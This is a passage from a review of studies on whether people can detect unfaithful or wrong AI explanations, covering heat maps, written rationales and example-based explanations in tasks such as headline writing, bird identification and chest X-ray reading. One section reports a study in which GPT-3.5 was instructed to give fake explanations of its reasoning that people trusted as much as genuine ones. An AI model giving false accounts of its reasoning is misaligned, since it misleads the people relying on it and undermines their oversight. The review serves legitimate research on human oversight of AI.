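In the same experiment, faithful explanations could lead people into error. Even the most accurate classifier made about one mistake in each set of 15 tweets. People who had labelled the misclassified tweet correctly switched to the wrong label in 36% of cases when they saw faithful highlights, 17% when they saw random ones and 6% when they saw none. These percentages are rough because each person had only about one chance to make such a switch, but the difference between faithful highlights and none was significant.

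### Removing the visible clues

Participants who knew that age shows in the face could reject random patches on a wall as an explanation without knowing anything about the network. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this kind of clue in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by inventing a task that nobody could have prior knowledge of.

Participants saw a jagged line of 200 points. One stretch of 30 points contained either a peak, which a simulated AI labelled A, or a valley, which it labelled B. The rest of the line had random bumps of about the same size, so people needed a heat map to find that stretch. The researchers shifted the map's highlighted region sideways so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true one, and the maps looked alike at every level. They call this overlap "correctness", and it corresponds to faithfulness here because they had defined the AI's rule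 themselves.

Each of the 200 participants saw maps of only one level. They practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's actual label after each one, and then predicted its label for 20 more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions | People who could name the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
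| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

On average, people's predictions were clearly less accurate with maps that had 70% or 55% overlap than with fully correct maps. The result for 85% overlap was inconclusive, since the data were consistent with anything from a drop of about 15 percentage points to a slight rise. Individual results varied widely. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 75% right.

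During practice, people could see that the highlighted shape often failed to match the label. Yet 40% of those shown maps with 70% overlap and 37% of those shown maps with 55% overlap agreed afterwards that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those shown fully correct maps. The bad maps lowered people's confidence, but many who did barely better than chance still thought they understood the AI.

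People's ratings of the explanations were also least useful when the explanations were bad. With fully correct maps, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict better (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43), but at the other levels of correctness, most correlations were close to zero. Asking readers how good an explanation seems would therefore be a weak safeguard. Baer and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they suspected the maps were wrong, so the experiment measures the damage unfaithful explanations do, not how often people detect them.

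### Genuine and fake reasons for a headline

People may judge explanations better when they have something to compare them with. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that people trust responses with unfaithful explanations as much as responses with genuine ones when they see each in isolation. The 2024 study also tested what happened when people could compare the responses.

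In one study, 99 people imagined being a news reporter who used AI assistants to write headlines. For each of two article extracts, they read eleven responses one at a time, most of them written by the language model GPT-3.5. They rated each response on a five-point scale for statements such as "I trust this assistant". Afterwards they ranked responses by trustworthiness, three or four at a time.

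The responses differed because the researchers had given the model different instructions:

- explain the choice of headline, either before or after giving it
- give a headline followed by a "completely fake explanation" that differed from the actual logic
- do either of these while referring to earlier headlines, which for the fake version were unrelated to the article

One response had no explanation, only an opening claim that the assistant had thought deeply.

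When people rated the responses one at a time, the type of response had no detectable effect on trust (p = 0.60). Average ratings were close to 4 out of 5 whether the explanation was genuine or fake. When the same people ranked responses against one another, they put those with fake explanations below those with genuine ones (p-values below one in a million).

Sharma and colleagues conclude that people may recognise misleading replies when they can compare them, but are poor at catching one shown alone. This is the most encouraging result so far for showing several explanations. But part of the contrast may come from how the researchers measured trust. Most people agreed with every statement about every response, which left the ratings little room to differ. A ranking makes people order the responses even if they see only a slight difference, and a slight preference that most people share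 produces a very small p-value. Having people rate the responses side by side on the same five-point scale would show whether the comparison itself changed their judgement.

The ranking also suggests that participants hadn't recognised the fake explanations as false. They trusted a response with a fake explanation more than the one that only claimed deep thought. Someone who had caught the assistant lying about its reasons would be unlikely to trust it more than an assistant that gave none.

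Each instruction produced a separate response with its own headline and explanation, so participants weren't comparing explanations of one decision. Someone who preferred the genuine explanation might only have preferred the headline that came with it. Because the explanations were about different headlines, participants also couldn't use one to tell that another was misleading.

It is also uncertain how faithful any of these explanations were. The researchers told the model to give a false account of its reasoning, but they acknowledge that they couldn't check whether it had done so, or whether its supposedly genuine accounts were accurate. Some fakes may also have been easy to spot because they referred to unrelated articles, and participants said that irrelevant information reduced their trust. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and newer models may produce less clumsy fakes.

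### Explanations of competing predictions

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran a larger set of experiments in *HIVE*, also with both single and side-by-side judgements. They recruited 950 people, in 19 groups of 50, to judge explanations from image classifiers. Most of the images showed bird species that few participants would know. Of the four methods tested, Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heat maps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to parts of earlier photographs, a form of example-based explanation.

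In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The last column of this table gives d', which measures how well participants distinguished correct predictions from incorrect ones, calculated from the group averages.

| Method | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
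| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions.

In the other task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and tried to choose the correct one. The researchers removed the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the classifier was right, people chose correctly 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the classifier was wrong, people's accuracy fell to 26.4% with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

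Participants in the heat-map groups also had to pick the option they thought the classifier had predicted. When the classifier was wrong, people who saw Grad-CAM maps identified its answer 53.6% of the time, about twice as often as they found the correct one. Comparing the maps gave them some information about what the classifier favoured but almost none about whether it was right. Faithful explanations ought to work this way, but a reader who looks for the most convincing map may therefore be drawn to the classifier's mistake.

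BagNet's explanations are guaranteed to be faithful but can still be hard to use. The model makes a separate heat map for each species, adds up the values in each map and predicts the species with the highest total. The prediction is therefore based directly on the maps, and a person only has to find the one with the strongest colours. People managed this 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues think the leading maps look too similar for people to tell apart, and a second map can't help someone who can't see how it differs from the first.

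The results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree may understate how useful those methods are. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores and sorted the matching image parts by species, so participants couldn't follow the classifier's real procedure. Kim and colleagues simplified the displays because people in their pilot studies found the full explanations overwhelming.

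These experiments tested whether people could spot wrong predictions, and none included a deliberately unfaithful explanation. As with the headlines, the explanations people compared each supported a different answer.

### Does the most convincing explanation win because it is faithful?

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes a survey in which 148 respondents from universities compared explanations of how a neural network had recognised pictures of familiar animals, such as elephants and zebras. For each picture, they saw up to six heat maps, without the names of the methods, and chose up to two as the best. ProtoPNet earned 1,045 points, ahead of ACE with 763 and RISE with 643. ACE looks for visual concepts that the network uses, and RISE hides random parts of the picture and records how the output changes.

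Respondents also stated which parts of each animal they considered most important for recognising it, and their choice of heat map was related to these expectations. For example, ACE did well among people who expected an elephant's trunk to matter, and ProtoPNet did well among those who expected a tiger's or zebra's stripes to matter. People seem to have preferred maps that matched how they would recognise the animal themselves. If the network had recognised zebras by the grass around them, a faithful map would have highlighted the grass, and respondents would probably have chosen a different map.

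Another result is consistent with this. Respondents with experience of explanation methods preferred ProtoPNet, while those without it preferred ACE. An explanation's faithfulness doesn't depend on who views it, so at least one group based its preference on something other than faithfulness.

The survey didn't measure faithfulness, so it can't show whether the winning maps were more faithful than the losing ones. An automatic score might not settle this, because different measures of faithfulness can lead to different conclusions, as Sun points out. The maps may also not all have explained the same decision. Kim and colleagues describe ProtoPNet as a network built to explain itself. If the survey used it that way, ProtoPNet's maps explained a different network's decision from the one RISE explained.

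A reader who always chooses the most plausible explanation can seem skilled at detecting unfaithful ones if those are usually less plausible. Suppose she sees one faithful and one unfaithful explanation of each decision. If the faithful one is more plausible in 90% of pairs, she will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the model.

This strategy can fail badly with the photographs in Chu and colleagues' experiment. If the reader compared the good network's own map with random patches, she would correctly choose the map that highlights the face. Now suppose the prediction comes from the network that estimates age from the brightness of the background. She compares its own map, which highlights the wall, with one borrowed from the good network, which highlights the face. If she chooses the face again, she rejects the true explanation and accepts one that hides a serious fault,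 the kind people hope explanations will expose.

To tell whether people detect misleading explanations or just prefer plausible ones, researchers need to include faithful explanations that look odd and unfaithful ones that look sensible. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) did this with invented image classifiers, whose explanations were either faithful or unfaithful and either did or didn't fit what people already knew. But participants saw only one explanation for each classifier and decided whether to recommend that classifier, so the study tested trust and didn't have them compare explanations.

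### The closest design to a direct test

*Dissenting Explanations* comes closest to the comparison between groups that the question requires. In this 2023 experiment, participants saw an AI's prediction of whether a review was real or deceptive. One group saw an explanation supporting the prediction. Another saw the same explanation, followed by a second model's prediction and an explanation supporting that prediction. But because the two explanations concerned different models' decisions, they could disagree completely and both be faithful. A participant who became more doubtful of the AI's answer had therefore not necessarily found anything wrong with its explanation.

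No study seems to have directly tested people with two explanations of the same decision, but Baer and colleagues' materials would make such a test fairly easy to build. Suppose the peak that decides the label runs from point 80 to point 109, and the heat map highlights points 89 to 118. The map covers 21 of the peak's 30 points (70%) and looks as sensible as a correct one. A counterfactual could then show the same line with the peak at points 80 to 109 turned into a valley, which changes the AI's label from A to B. One group would see only the heat map, and the other would see both explanations. Everyone would judge whether the map was accurate, and some of the maps would be fully correct.

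If the counterfactuals were always right, participants could succeed just by checking whether the two regions matched. In ordinary use, people don't know which of two conflicting explanations to believe. Some of the counterfactuals would therefore have to be wrong too, and participants would need to identify the faulty explanation.

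## Chest X-ray reading with a written reason and a heat map

In the chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, clinicians saw some of an AI's decisions with a heat map, some with a written explanation and some with both. This lets us compare the same written explanation with and without a heat map beside it. But participants judged the AI's answer, not the explanation, so the study measures how well they resisted wrong advice. We have to infer from that whether anyone recognised a bad explanation.

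### One suggested finding per X-ray

The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialists, although some were training to be radiologists. Candidates first had to score at least 8 out of 12 on three test X-rays, according to *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning* (Kayser, 2025), a thesis that reports the study in more detail. About half had trained or worked mainly in Romania, and 29% in the United Kingdom.

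Each participant looked at 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. Every X-ray came with a line about the patient and a single finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia. Participants rated the finding "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". One block had no explanations, one had heat maps, one had written explanations and one had both. The researchers shuffled the order of the blocks and rotated the images between them, so that each image appeared equally often in every condition. They presented the blocks as the work of four different AIs, but a single classifier made all the predictions. They selected the cases so that the classifier was right in 56 of the 80, or 70%.

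Participants saw the AI's suggestion from the start and never recorded a diagnosis of their own, so the study can't show how often an explanation changed someone's mind. Kayser showed the suggestion first because this makes people rely on an AI more, and he wanted them to engage with its explanations.

Grad-CAM produced the heat maps from the classifier. A language model trained on sentences from real radiology reports produced the written explanations. It received the image and the classifier's suggested finding, and wrote a reason for that finding. For example, it supported a suggestion of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, by mentioning streaky shadows at the base of the lungs.

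### Sorting the cases

Three experienced radiologists decided by majority vote whether each suggested finding was present. They also rated the heat map, the written explanation and the two together for factual correctness, from 1 to 7. If the AI was right, they rated how correctly the explanation accounted for the finding in that image, and if it was wrong, they rated how correctly the explanation identified features relevant to the suggested finding. An explanation of a wrong diagnosis could therefore score well by describing a shadow that was in the image and might have meant bleeding in another patient.

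Kayser and colleagues averaged the three ratings and split each type of explanation into a lower-rated and a higher-rated half. They then grouped the explanations by half and by whether the advice was right.

| | Lower-rated explanation | Higher-rated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Revealing | Misleading |
| Right advice | Confusing | Convincing |

In revealing and convincing cases, the quality of the explanation matches the correctness of the advice, so a clinician who accepts the AI's suggestion only when its explanation looks medically sound will get these cases right. The same strategy fails in misleading and confusing cases, which the researchers call "deceptive", although nobody designed them to deceive. In one confusing case, the AI correctly suggested aspiration (food or fluid in the lungs). But the written explanation listed atelectasis first and mentioned aspiration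 only as another possibility, and participants did worse than without an explanation.

These labels are relative, so a "higher-rated" explanation is better than others of its type but may still contain errors. The radiologists agreed only moderately about which findings were present (kappa values of 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), even after the researchers had removed the most disputed images. Some participants who accepted "wrong" advice may therefore have had good reason to.

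### Accuracy on right and wrong advice

The percentages below are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences in participants' skill and image difficulty. Accuracy means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The last row gives d', a measure of how well participants told right advice from wrong, calculated from the two rows above it.

| | No explanation | Heat map | Written | Both |
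|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 67.0% | 65.4% | 65.5% | 66.3% |
| Right advice | 73.8% | 71.4% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| Wrong advice | 52.7% | 53.1% | 46.4% | 53.7% |
| d' | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Across all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. In every condition, participants would have done better by accepting all of the AI's suggestions, which were right 70% of the time.

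When the AI's advice was wrong, people's accuracy with only the written explanation was 7.3 percentage points lower than with both explanations and, by the researchers' estimate, 6.2 points lower than with only heat maps (the averages in the table give 6.7). Written explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI in general. They accepted 67.3% of suggestions with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* found a similar effect a year later.

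Adding a heat map to the text removed this disadvantage, but people were still no better at telling right advice from wrong than they were without any explanation. The d' values are 0.68 and 0.70, a difference far too small to be meaningful. On this evidence, text with a heat map is a safer choice for a hospital than text alone. Any argument for showing both explanations instead of none has to rest on results for particular kinds of case.

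| | No explanation | Heat map | Written | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | 54.4% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Misleading | 51.0% | 46.8% | 40.9% | 47.6% |
| Confusing | 70.2% | 64.7% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Convincing | 77.3% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| Quality matches advice | 70.2% | 72.0% | 69.4% | 76.5% |
| Quality does not match | 63.9% | 59.0% | 62.4% | 60.0% |

The misleading cases matter most here because they pair a wrong diagnosis with a medically plausible explanation. When people saw only the written explanation, they rejected the wrong advice 40.9% of the time, about 10 percentage points less often than with no explanation. Adding a heat map reversed about two-thirds of that drop. People who saw both explanations were still slightly more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis than people who saw neither.

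Accuracy was highest with the combination when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. It was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 higher than with text alone and 4.5 higher than with heat maps alone. When the two didn't match, accuracy with the combination was 3.9 points lower than with no explanation (p = .06). Clinicians would see both kinds of case, and the gains and losses cancelled out over the whole set.

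### How firm the differences are

Kayser and colleagues compared many pairs of conditions, and with enough comparisons some differences will look significant by chance. They therefore repeated the tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard to limit the share of false discoveries. In matching cases, the combination's advantages over text and over no explanation remained significant. Its advantage over heat maps in those cases was no longer significant at the usual 5% threshold, and neither was any difference in the misleading cases, including the 10-point drop with text. The researchers didn't publish corrected results for the 7.3-point and 6.2-point differences on wrong advice, which both had p-values below .05 before correction.

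The combination's 4.5-point advantage over heat maps in matching cases probably also reflects a different mix of cases. Matching cases are either revealing or convincing. The combination was 1.7 points worse than heat maps in revealing cases and 4.3 points better in convincing ones, so its overall advantage could not exceed 4.3 points if both conditions had the same mix. The combination's matching cases probably included a larger share of right advice, on which people did better in every condition. The published averages imply that the advice was right in about 76% of matching cases for the combination and 67% for heat maps.

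If right advice made up 70% of the matching cases in every condition, the same averages would put the combination about 4.6 points ahead of no explanation, 5.0 ahead of text and 2.5 ahead of heat maps. These are rough estimates from rounded figures. Most of the lead over heat maps comes from convincing cases, where the AI was right and its explanation was sound, so there was nothing misleading to detect.

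### Do the two explanations complement each other?

Kayser and colleagues conclude that the two forms of explanation complement each other and that participants could combine what they saw with what they read. That may be why people resisted wrong advice better with both explanations than with text alone. But the heat map may have helped regardless of what the text said, or the text may have been less persuasive because it appeared on the screen with the heat map.

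The results on wrong advice give little support to the idea of integration. People were right 53.7% of the time with both explanations, 53.1% with the heat map alone and 52.7% with no explanation. Having both was better than having text alone, but almost no better than having the heat map alone. If comparing the two explanations had exposed mistakes that neither exposed alone, people should have done clearly better with both than with just the heat map.

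The researchers have better evidence that people noticed how good the explanations were. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people accepted the AI's advice when its explanation was in the higher-rated half.

| | No explanation | Heat map | Written | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 7.1 | 13.5 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Wrong advice | 3.4 | 12.6 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

The first column isn't zero, even though participants in that condition saw no explanations. The researchers sorted their images by the average rating of the explanations that other people saw. The images with better explanations were probably ones where the suggested finding also looked more convincing. The other columns are informative only where they exceed this baseline.

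When the AI's advice was right, people who saw text responded to its quality hardly more than people who saw no text. They responded more strongly to quality with a heat map, and most strongly with both explanations. Kayser reports a matching result from the statistical model, in which whether the advice was right significantly changed the effect of an explanation's quality for heat maps and for the combination, but not for text alone. This supports the view that the two forms complement each other when the AI is right. When the advice was wrong, the combination had no such advantage, with a difference of 10.1 points compared with 12.6 for the heat map alone.

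Decision times also seem too short for careful comparison. Participants took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Kayser welcomes the finding that the combination took no longer than text alone. However, a heat map alone added 3.6 seconds and text alone added 6.8, so people who studied both as closely as they studied each one alone would have needed about 10 extra seconds, but participants took only 7. Checking one explanation against the other should have taken even longer. People may have looked at the map while thinking about the text, but they may also have skimmed one of the two.

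Some participants noticed contradictions. One couldn't understand why the heat map sometimes pointed to one side of the chest while the text discussed the other, and another called this version "a little bit hard to work with". Showing several explanations should reveal this kind of evidence, but these participants described it as confusing rather than as a warning about the AI. Kayser doesn't report how often the two explanations conflicted, or whether people rejected more wrong advice when they did.

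The simplest way to find out whether contradictions helped would be to compare accuracy when the written explanation and heat map conflicted with accuracy when they agreed. Another group could see the written explanation beside a panel of the same size with general information about the disease. This panel would contain no evidence about the AI's decision, so if the group also resisted wrong advice better than people who saw only the text, the benefit would have come from the panel distracting them from the text.

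### Preferences and usefulness

After the four blocks, participants ranked the four supposed AIs. The AI with only written explanations had the best average rank (1.85), followed by the AI with both written explanations and heat maps (2.05), the AI with no explanations (2.98) and the AI with only heat maps (3.11). The AI with both received slightly more first places than the AI with only written explanations (40.0% against 38.9%), but also more third and fourth places. On average, participants guessed that the AI with only heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with only written explanations, although all four were equally accurate.

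People liked the text explanations most, even though these did the most to make them accept wrong advice. They also rated text the most useful when scoring explanations case by case. A hospital that chose its display based on a satisfaction survey could easily end up showing text alone.

The case-by-case ratings contain one sign that clinicians can make use of a bad explanation. When participants correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated heat maps as more useful the worse the radiologists had judged them. A map that highlighted the wrong place had apparently helped them see that the diagnosis was wrong. This pattern didn't appear for text alone or for the two combined. If the second explanation had made the faults of the first easier to spot, participants should have rated poor combinations as more useful too.

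### Wrong reasons for right answers in bird identification

An explanation can be wrong even when the AI is right, as in the confusing cases. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) had already studied this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, in which 136 people identified bird species with an AI's help. They examined how incorrect explanations in ordinary language affect people's decisions, and whether the person's expertise and the explanation's assertiveness matter. They noted that earlier research had concentrated on wrong advice and mostly neglected wrong explanations of right advice.

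Kayser and colleagues describe three differences between the bird and X-ray studies, apart from their subjects. The X-ray study graded how correct each explanation was, while the bird study classed explanations only as correct or incorrect. The X-ray study also rated explanations of wrong advice, which made it possible to identify misleading cases. Only the X-ray study combined text with a visual explanation, so the bird study provides no evidence for or against the benefit of showing both.

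In a later article, *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) found that imperfect explanations affected how much people relied on the AI and how well people and AI performed together. They also found that people's cognitive styles affected their decisions with different forms of explanation. These results add some support to the general finding that explanation quality matters. But the article has the same six authors and the same number of participants as the bird study, so it may analyse the same data and shouldn't count as an independent replication.

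### Why the ratings can't reveal unfaithful explanations

The radiologists rated factual correctness without knowing what the classifier had relied on, so their ratings can't separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. This matters because the language model received the finding from the classifier and had learned to write what a radiologist would write about it. It could produce a good medical argument for pneumonia whatever had led the classifier to predict it.

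Suppose the classifier has learned that X-rays from a portable machine often show pneumonia, because hospitals use these machines for their sickest patients. It recognises the machine from a label in the corner of the image and predicts pneumonia, which this patient happens to have. The heat map highlights the label, while the text describes a real shadow in the right lung. Radiologists would rate the heat map low and the text high, so the study would class the heat map as confusing and the text as convincing, even though only the heat map is faithful to how the classifier made its prediction.

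A clinician who sees both explanations might notice that they conflict, realise that the AI is using the label and refuse to rely on its diagnosis. She would have found a serious fault in the AI, but if she then answered that pneumonia was not present, the study would record a mistake. If she instead looked at the shadow and accepted the diagnosis on her own judgement, the study would record a success, as it would for someone who had believed the text and ignored the map.

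Something like this may have happened in the study itself. One participant complained that the heat map often focused outside the lungs although the AI was diagnosing a lung disease, and trusted the AI less as a result. Grad-CAM may have produced inaccurate maps, or the classifier may have been using something outside the lungs. Kayser thinks heat maps are arguably more faithful than written explanations, but the study didn't test this. One test would be to cover the highlighted area and run the classifier again. If the prediction hardly changed, the map would probably be the misleading explanation. If the prediction disappeared, the participant would have been right to distrust the AI, and the written reason about the lungs would be doubtful.

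## Attributions, examples and decision boundaries shown together

The X-ray study paired two explanations, but other researchers have shown people as many as five kinds together. Participants in the other experiments predicted what a model would do or decided whether to take its advice. They were not asked to find an unfaithful explanation. In most of the experiments that compared several explanations with one, people who saw several did no better.

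### Predicting a model's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Their 32 participants, undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, worked with small neural networks of a kind that is now old. One task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other was to guess from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In each test, a participant saw one of five kinds of explanation:

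- LIME scores for five words or details
- an anchor, a short rule listing words or details that make the same output very likely whenever they are present
- a prototype, the typical case that the input most resembles
- a decision-boundary explanation, which edits the input step by step until the output changes, and so ends in a counterfactual
- a composite of all four

In the forward test, participants studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the first 16 again, this time with explanations, and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for a slightly altered version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

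The model was right on only half of the inputs, so people couldn't succeed just by giving the true answer. The explanations were always for a different input from the one being tested, so they couldn't reveal the answer. But no group repeated a test without explanations, so practice could account for some of the change between rounds.

The table shows that change in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two rows combine both tests, and the last two combine both datasets.

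| | Best single explanation | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Prototype: +3.7 (−6.0 to 13.4) | +3.8 (−7.3 to 14.9) |
| Income | LIME: +11.3 (2.4 to 20.1) | +0.3 (−10.0 to 10.6) |
| Forward test | LIME: +5.7 (−3.4 to 14.8) | −2.1 (−10.6 to 6.4) |
| Counterfactual test | Prototype: +9.5 (1.0 to 18.1) | +7.4 (−2.0 to 16.7) |

Every interval for the composite includes zero, but most also include gains of more than 10 points, so the experiment was too small to show that combining explanations doesn't help. In the income result, LIME helped on its own and the composite, which included LIME, apparently didn't. The gap between them is about 11 points, with an interval of roughly −3 to 25, so chance could have produced it.

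In one film review example, four explanations didn't help participants predict a model's output. The model classed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Participants had to predict its output after "teary" replaced "bittersweet", "vibrant" replaced "rich" and "devoid" replaced "human", which made the output negative. The anchor covered only sentences containing "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. LIME gave every word a weight below 0.04, which suggested that the changes wouldn't matter. The decision-boundary explanation listed other replacements that also made the output negative, and the prototype was an unrelated review with no important words marked. After seeing explanations, participants got only 7 of 13 predictions right, and no method improved accuracy over the first round.

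The composite gave readers a clue that LIME was misleading here, because it showed that replacing a few words could turn the output negative, even though LIME had given the original words almost no weight. But the two explanations don't strictly contradict each other, because LIME scored the words in the sentence and the replacements introduced new ones, such as "sappy". To use the clue, a reader would have had to know that LIME doesn't measure the effect of new words.

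Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The composite and LIME got the highest ratings on both datasets. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better after explanations they had rated highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for the income data was almost the same. A small link is still possible, but the ratings did not reliably show which explanations helped.

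### Predicting when a system will fail

Predicting whether a system will be right is closer to detecting a wrong answer. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) used a network, based on a 2017 design, that answered questions about photographs, such as "What is the man doing?" Participants saw the photograph and the question, but not the answer, and predicted whether the network would answer correctly.

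The 90 participants were in six groups of 15. One group had no explanations. Two groups saw heat maps of the areas or objects that had received the most weight, and another group could redraw the heat map to see how the answer changed. Another saw boxes around important objects, a diagram of how the objects were related and a written description. The last group saw all the explanations.

On average, people who saw explanations predicted better than people who didn't, but the improvement was statistically significant only for questions that the network got wrong. The group that saw all the explanations was no more accurate than the other groups. In interviews, participants blamed the amount of information, and some said conflicting explanations had confused them. As in the X-ray study, conflicting explanations seem to have bothered people more than they alerted them to a problem.

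People who rated an explanation as more helpful made better predictions on questions the network got right, but worse predictions on questions it got wrong. An explanation that makes the network seem likely to be right, whether or not it is, will produce this pattern.

### Combined explanations and advice about birds

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, measured how people use an AI's advice. Their 274 participants identified the birds in 12 photographs with the help of a reference picture of each species. For each photograph, they gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right 7 times out of 12.

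One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw SHAP highlighting on the photograph, and a third saw the two most similar photographs from the AI's training data. The combined group saw those two photographs with SHAP highlighting.

Casolin and colleagues used two measures of reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often participants switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often participants kept their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Higher is better for both. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the averages of these measures. They show d', which measures how well participants told right advice from wrong, and the criterion c, which is lower when people need less persuading to follow the AI.

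| | Advice only | Attribution | Examples | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 41.1% | 33.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| Relative self-reliance | 88.8% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 72.7% |
| Final accuracy | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.4% |
| d' | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| c | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

No form of explanation improved either kind of reliance compared with advice alone. When Casolin and colleagues pooled the two groups that saw examples, these participants kept their right answers less often than people with advice alone, by between 1.0 and 24.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval). But they switched to right advice more often than people who saw attributions, by between 0.3 and 32.9 points (99% interval). The combined explanation did not differ reliably from either of its parts.

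The values of d' and c are rough because some participants never faced the relevant kind of case, and the researchers scored them as 50%. Still, people were more willing to follow the AI with the combined explanation than with advice alone, as shown by a clear fall in c. They were no better at telling when they should follow it, and d' fell, though that fall is less certain.

In a second task, participants used the explanations to predict the AI's suggestions for four new photographs. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was of good quality, people who saw examples predicted its answer 33.6 points more often than people who saw attributions (±21.0). The examples helped them predict the AI's answer without helping them recognize that it was wrong. If a researcher had measured only simulatability, which is how well people can predict the AI's answers, examples would have looked like the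 better safeguard.

### Examples that show the AI's record

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) got a much better result from examples. They asked 26 people, most experienced with machine learning, to think aloud while guessing either someone's income level or someone's profession from a short biography. Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases with an AI that was right on 10 of them. With the AI, they saw LIME scores for half the cases and two similar training cases for each of the others.

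| Average accuracy | Alone | With attributions | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

With examples, people did better than they had on their own and better than the AI alone, which scored 62.5%. The sample is small, and Chen and colleagues treat the figures as exploratory. The recordings are more useful because they show why people overrode the AI.

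Some participants overrode the AI's prediction because they already had a firm view of the answer. One ignored a prediction of low income because they knew that truck drivers can earn good money. Others disagreed with how the explanation treated a feature, or saw a sign that the AI was unreliable on this sort of case.

People found many things to disagree with in the attributions, many of them trivial. Several participants rejected a correct prediction because they thought a feature should have had a different weight. Attributions could also make people less sure of a correct first answer. In the income task, participants looking at attributions switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one eight times. In five of those cases, they said they had no strong view and deferred to the AI.

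When participants saw examples, they first judged whether the examples really were similar to the case they were deciding, and sometimes noticed a detail they had missed. The most useful information was the AI's prediction and the true answer shown with each example, which let participants see whether the AI had been right about it. The next table adds up the 78 decisions, over both tasks, in which participants saw examples and the AI was wrong.

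| AI's predictions for the two examples | Decisions | Correctly rejected the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 |
| One wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Both right | 33 | 9 |

In this set, the AI was never wrong about both examples when it was right about the case itself, so two mistakes always meant it was wrong about the case too. The decisions come from only a few cases, which may also have varied in difficulty. But participants said that seeing two mistakes made them more confident in their own judgement.

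This probably explains much of the difference from the bird experiment. Casolin and colleagues left the labels off their examples so that examples and attributions would carry similar information. Their participants saw similar birds but couldn't see whether the AI had identified them correctly. Labelled examples are evidence about the AI's accuracy on similar cases, so they can help people spot a wrong answer, but not necessarily an unfaithful explanation.

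Chen and colleagues never showed attributions and examples together, though some participants asked for a combination, such as examples with the important words highlighted. The combined explanation in the bird experiment was similar, but it didn't help. People's preferences also didn't match their results. Of the eleven participants who preferred attributions, seven had done better with examples.

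### The cost of reading more

One possible reason for these weak results is that reading several explanations takes too much effort. If so, tired or hurried readers should get worse at telling right advice from wrong, which would lower d'. They might skip the explanations and rely on their own judgement, or accept the AI's answer to save effort.

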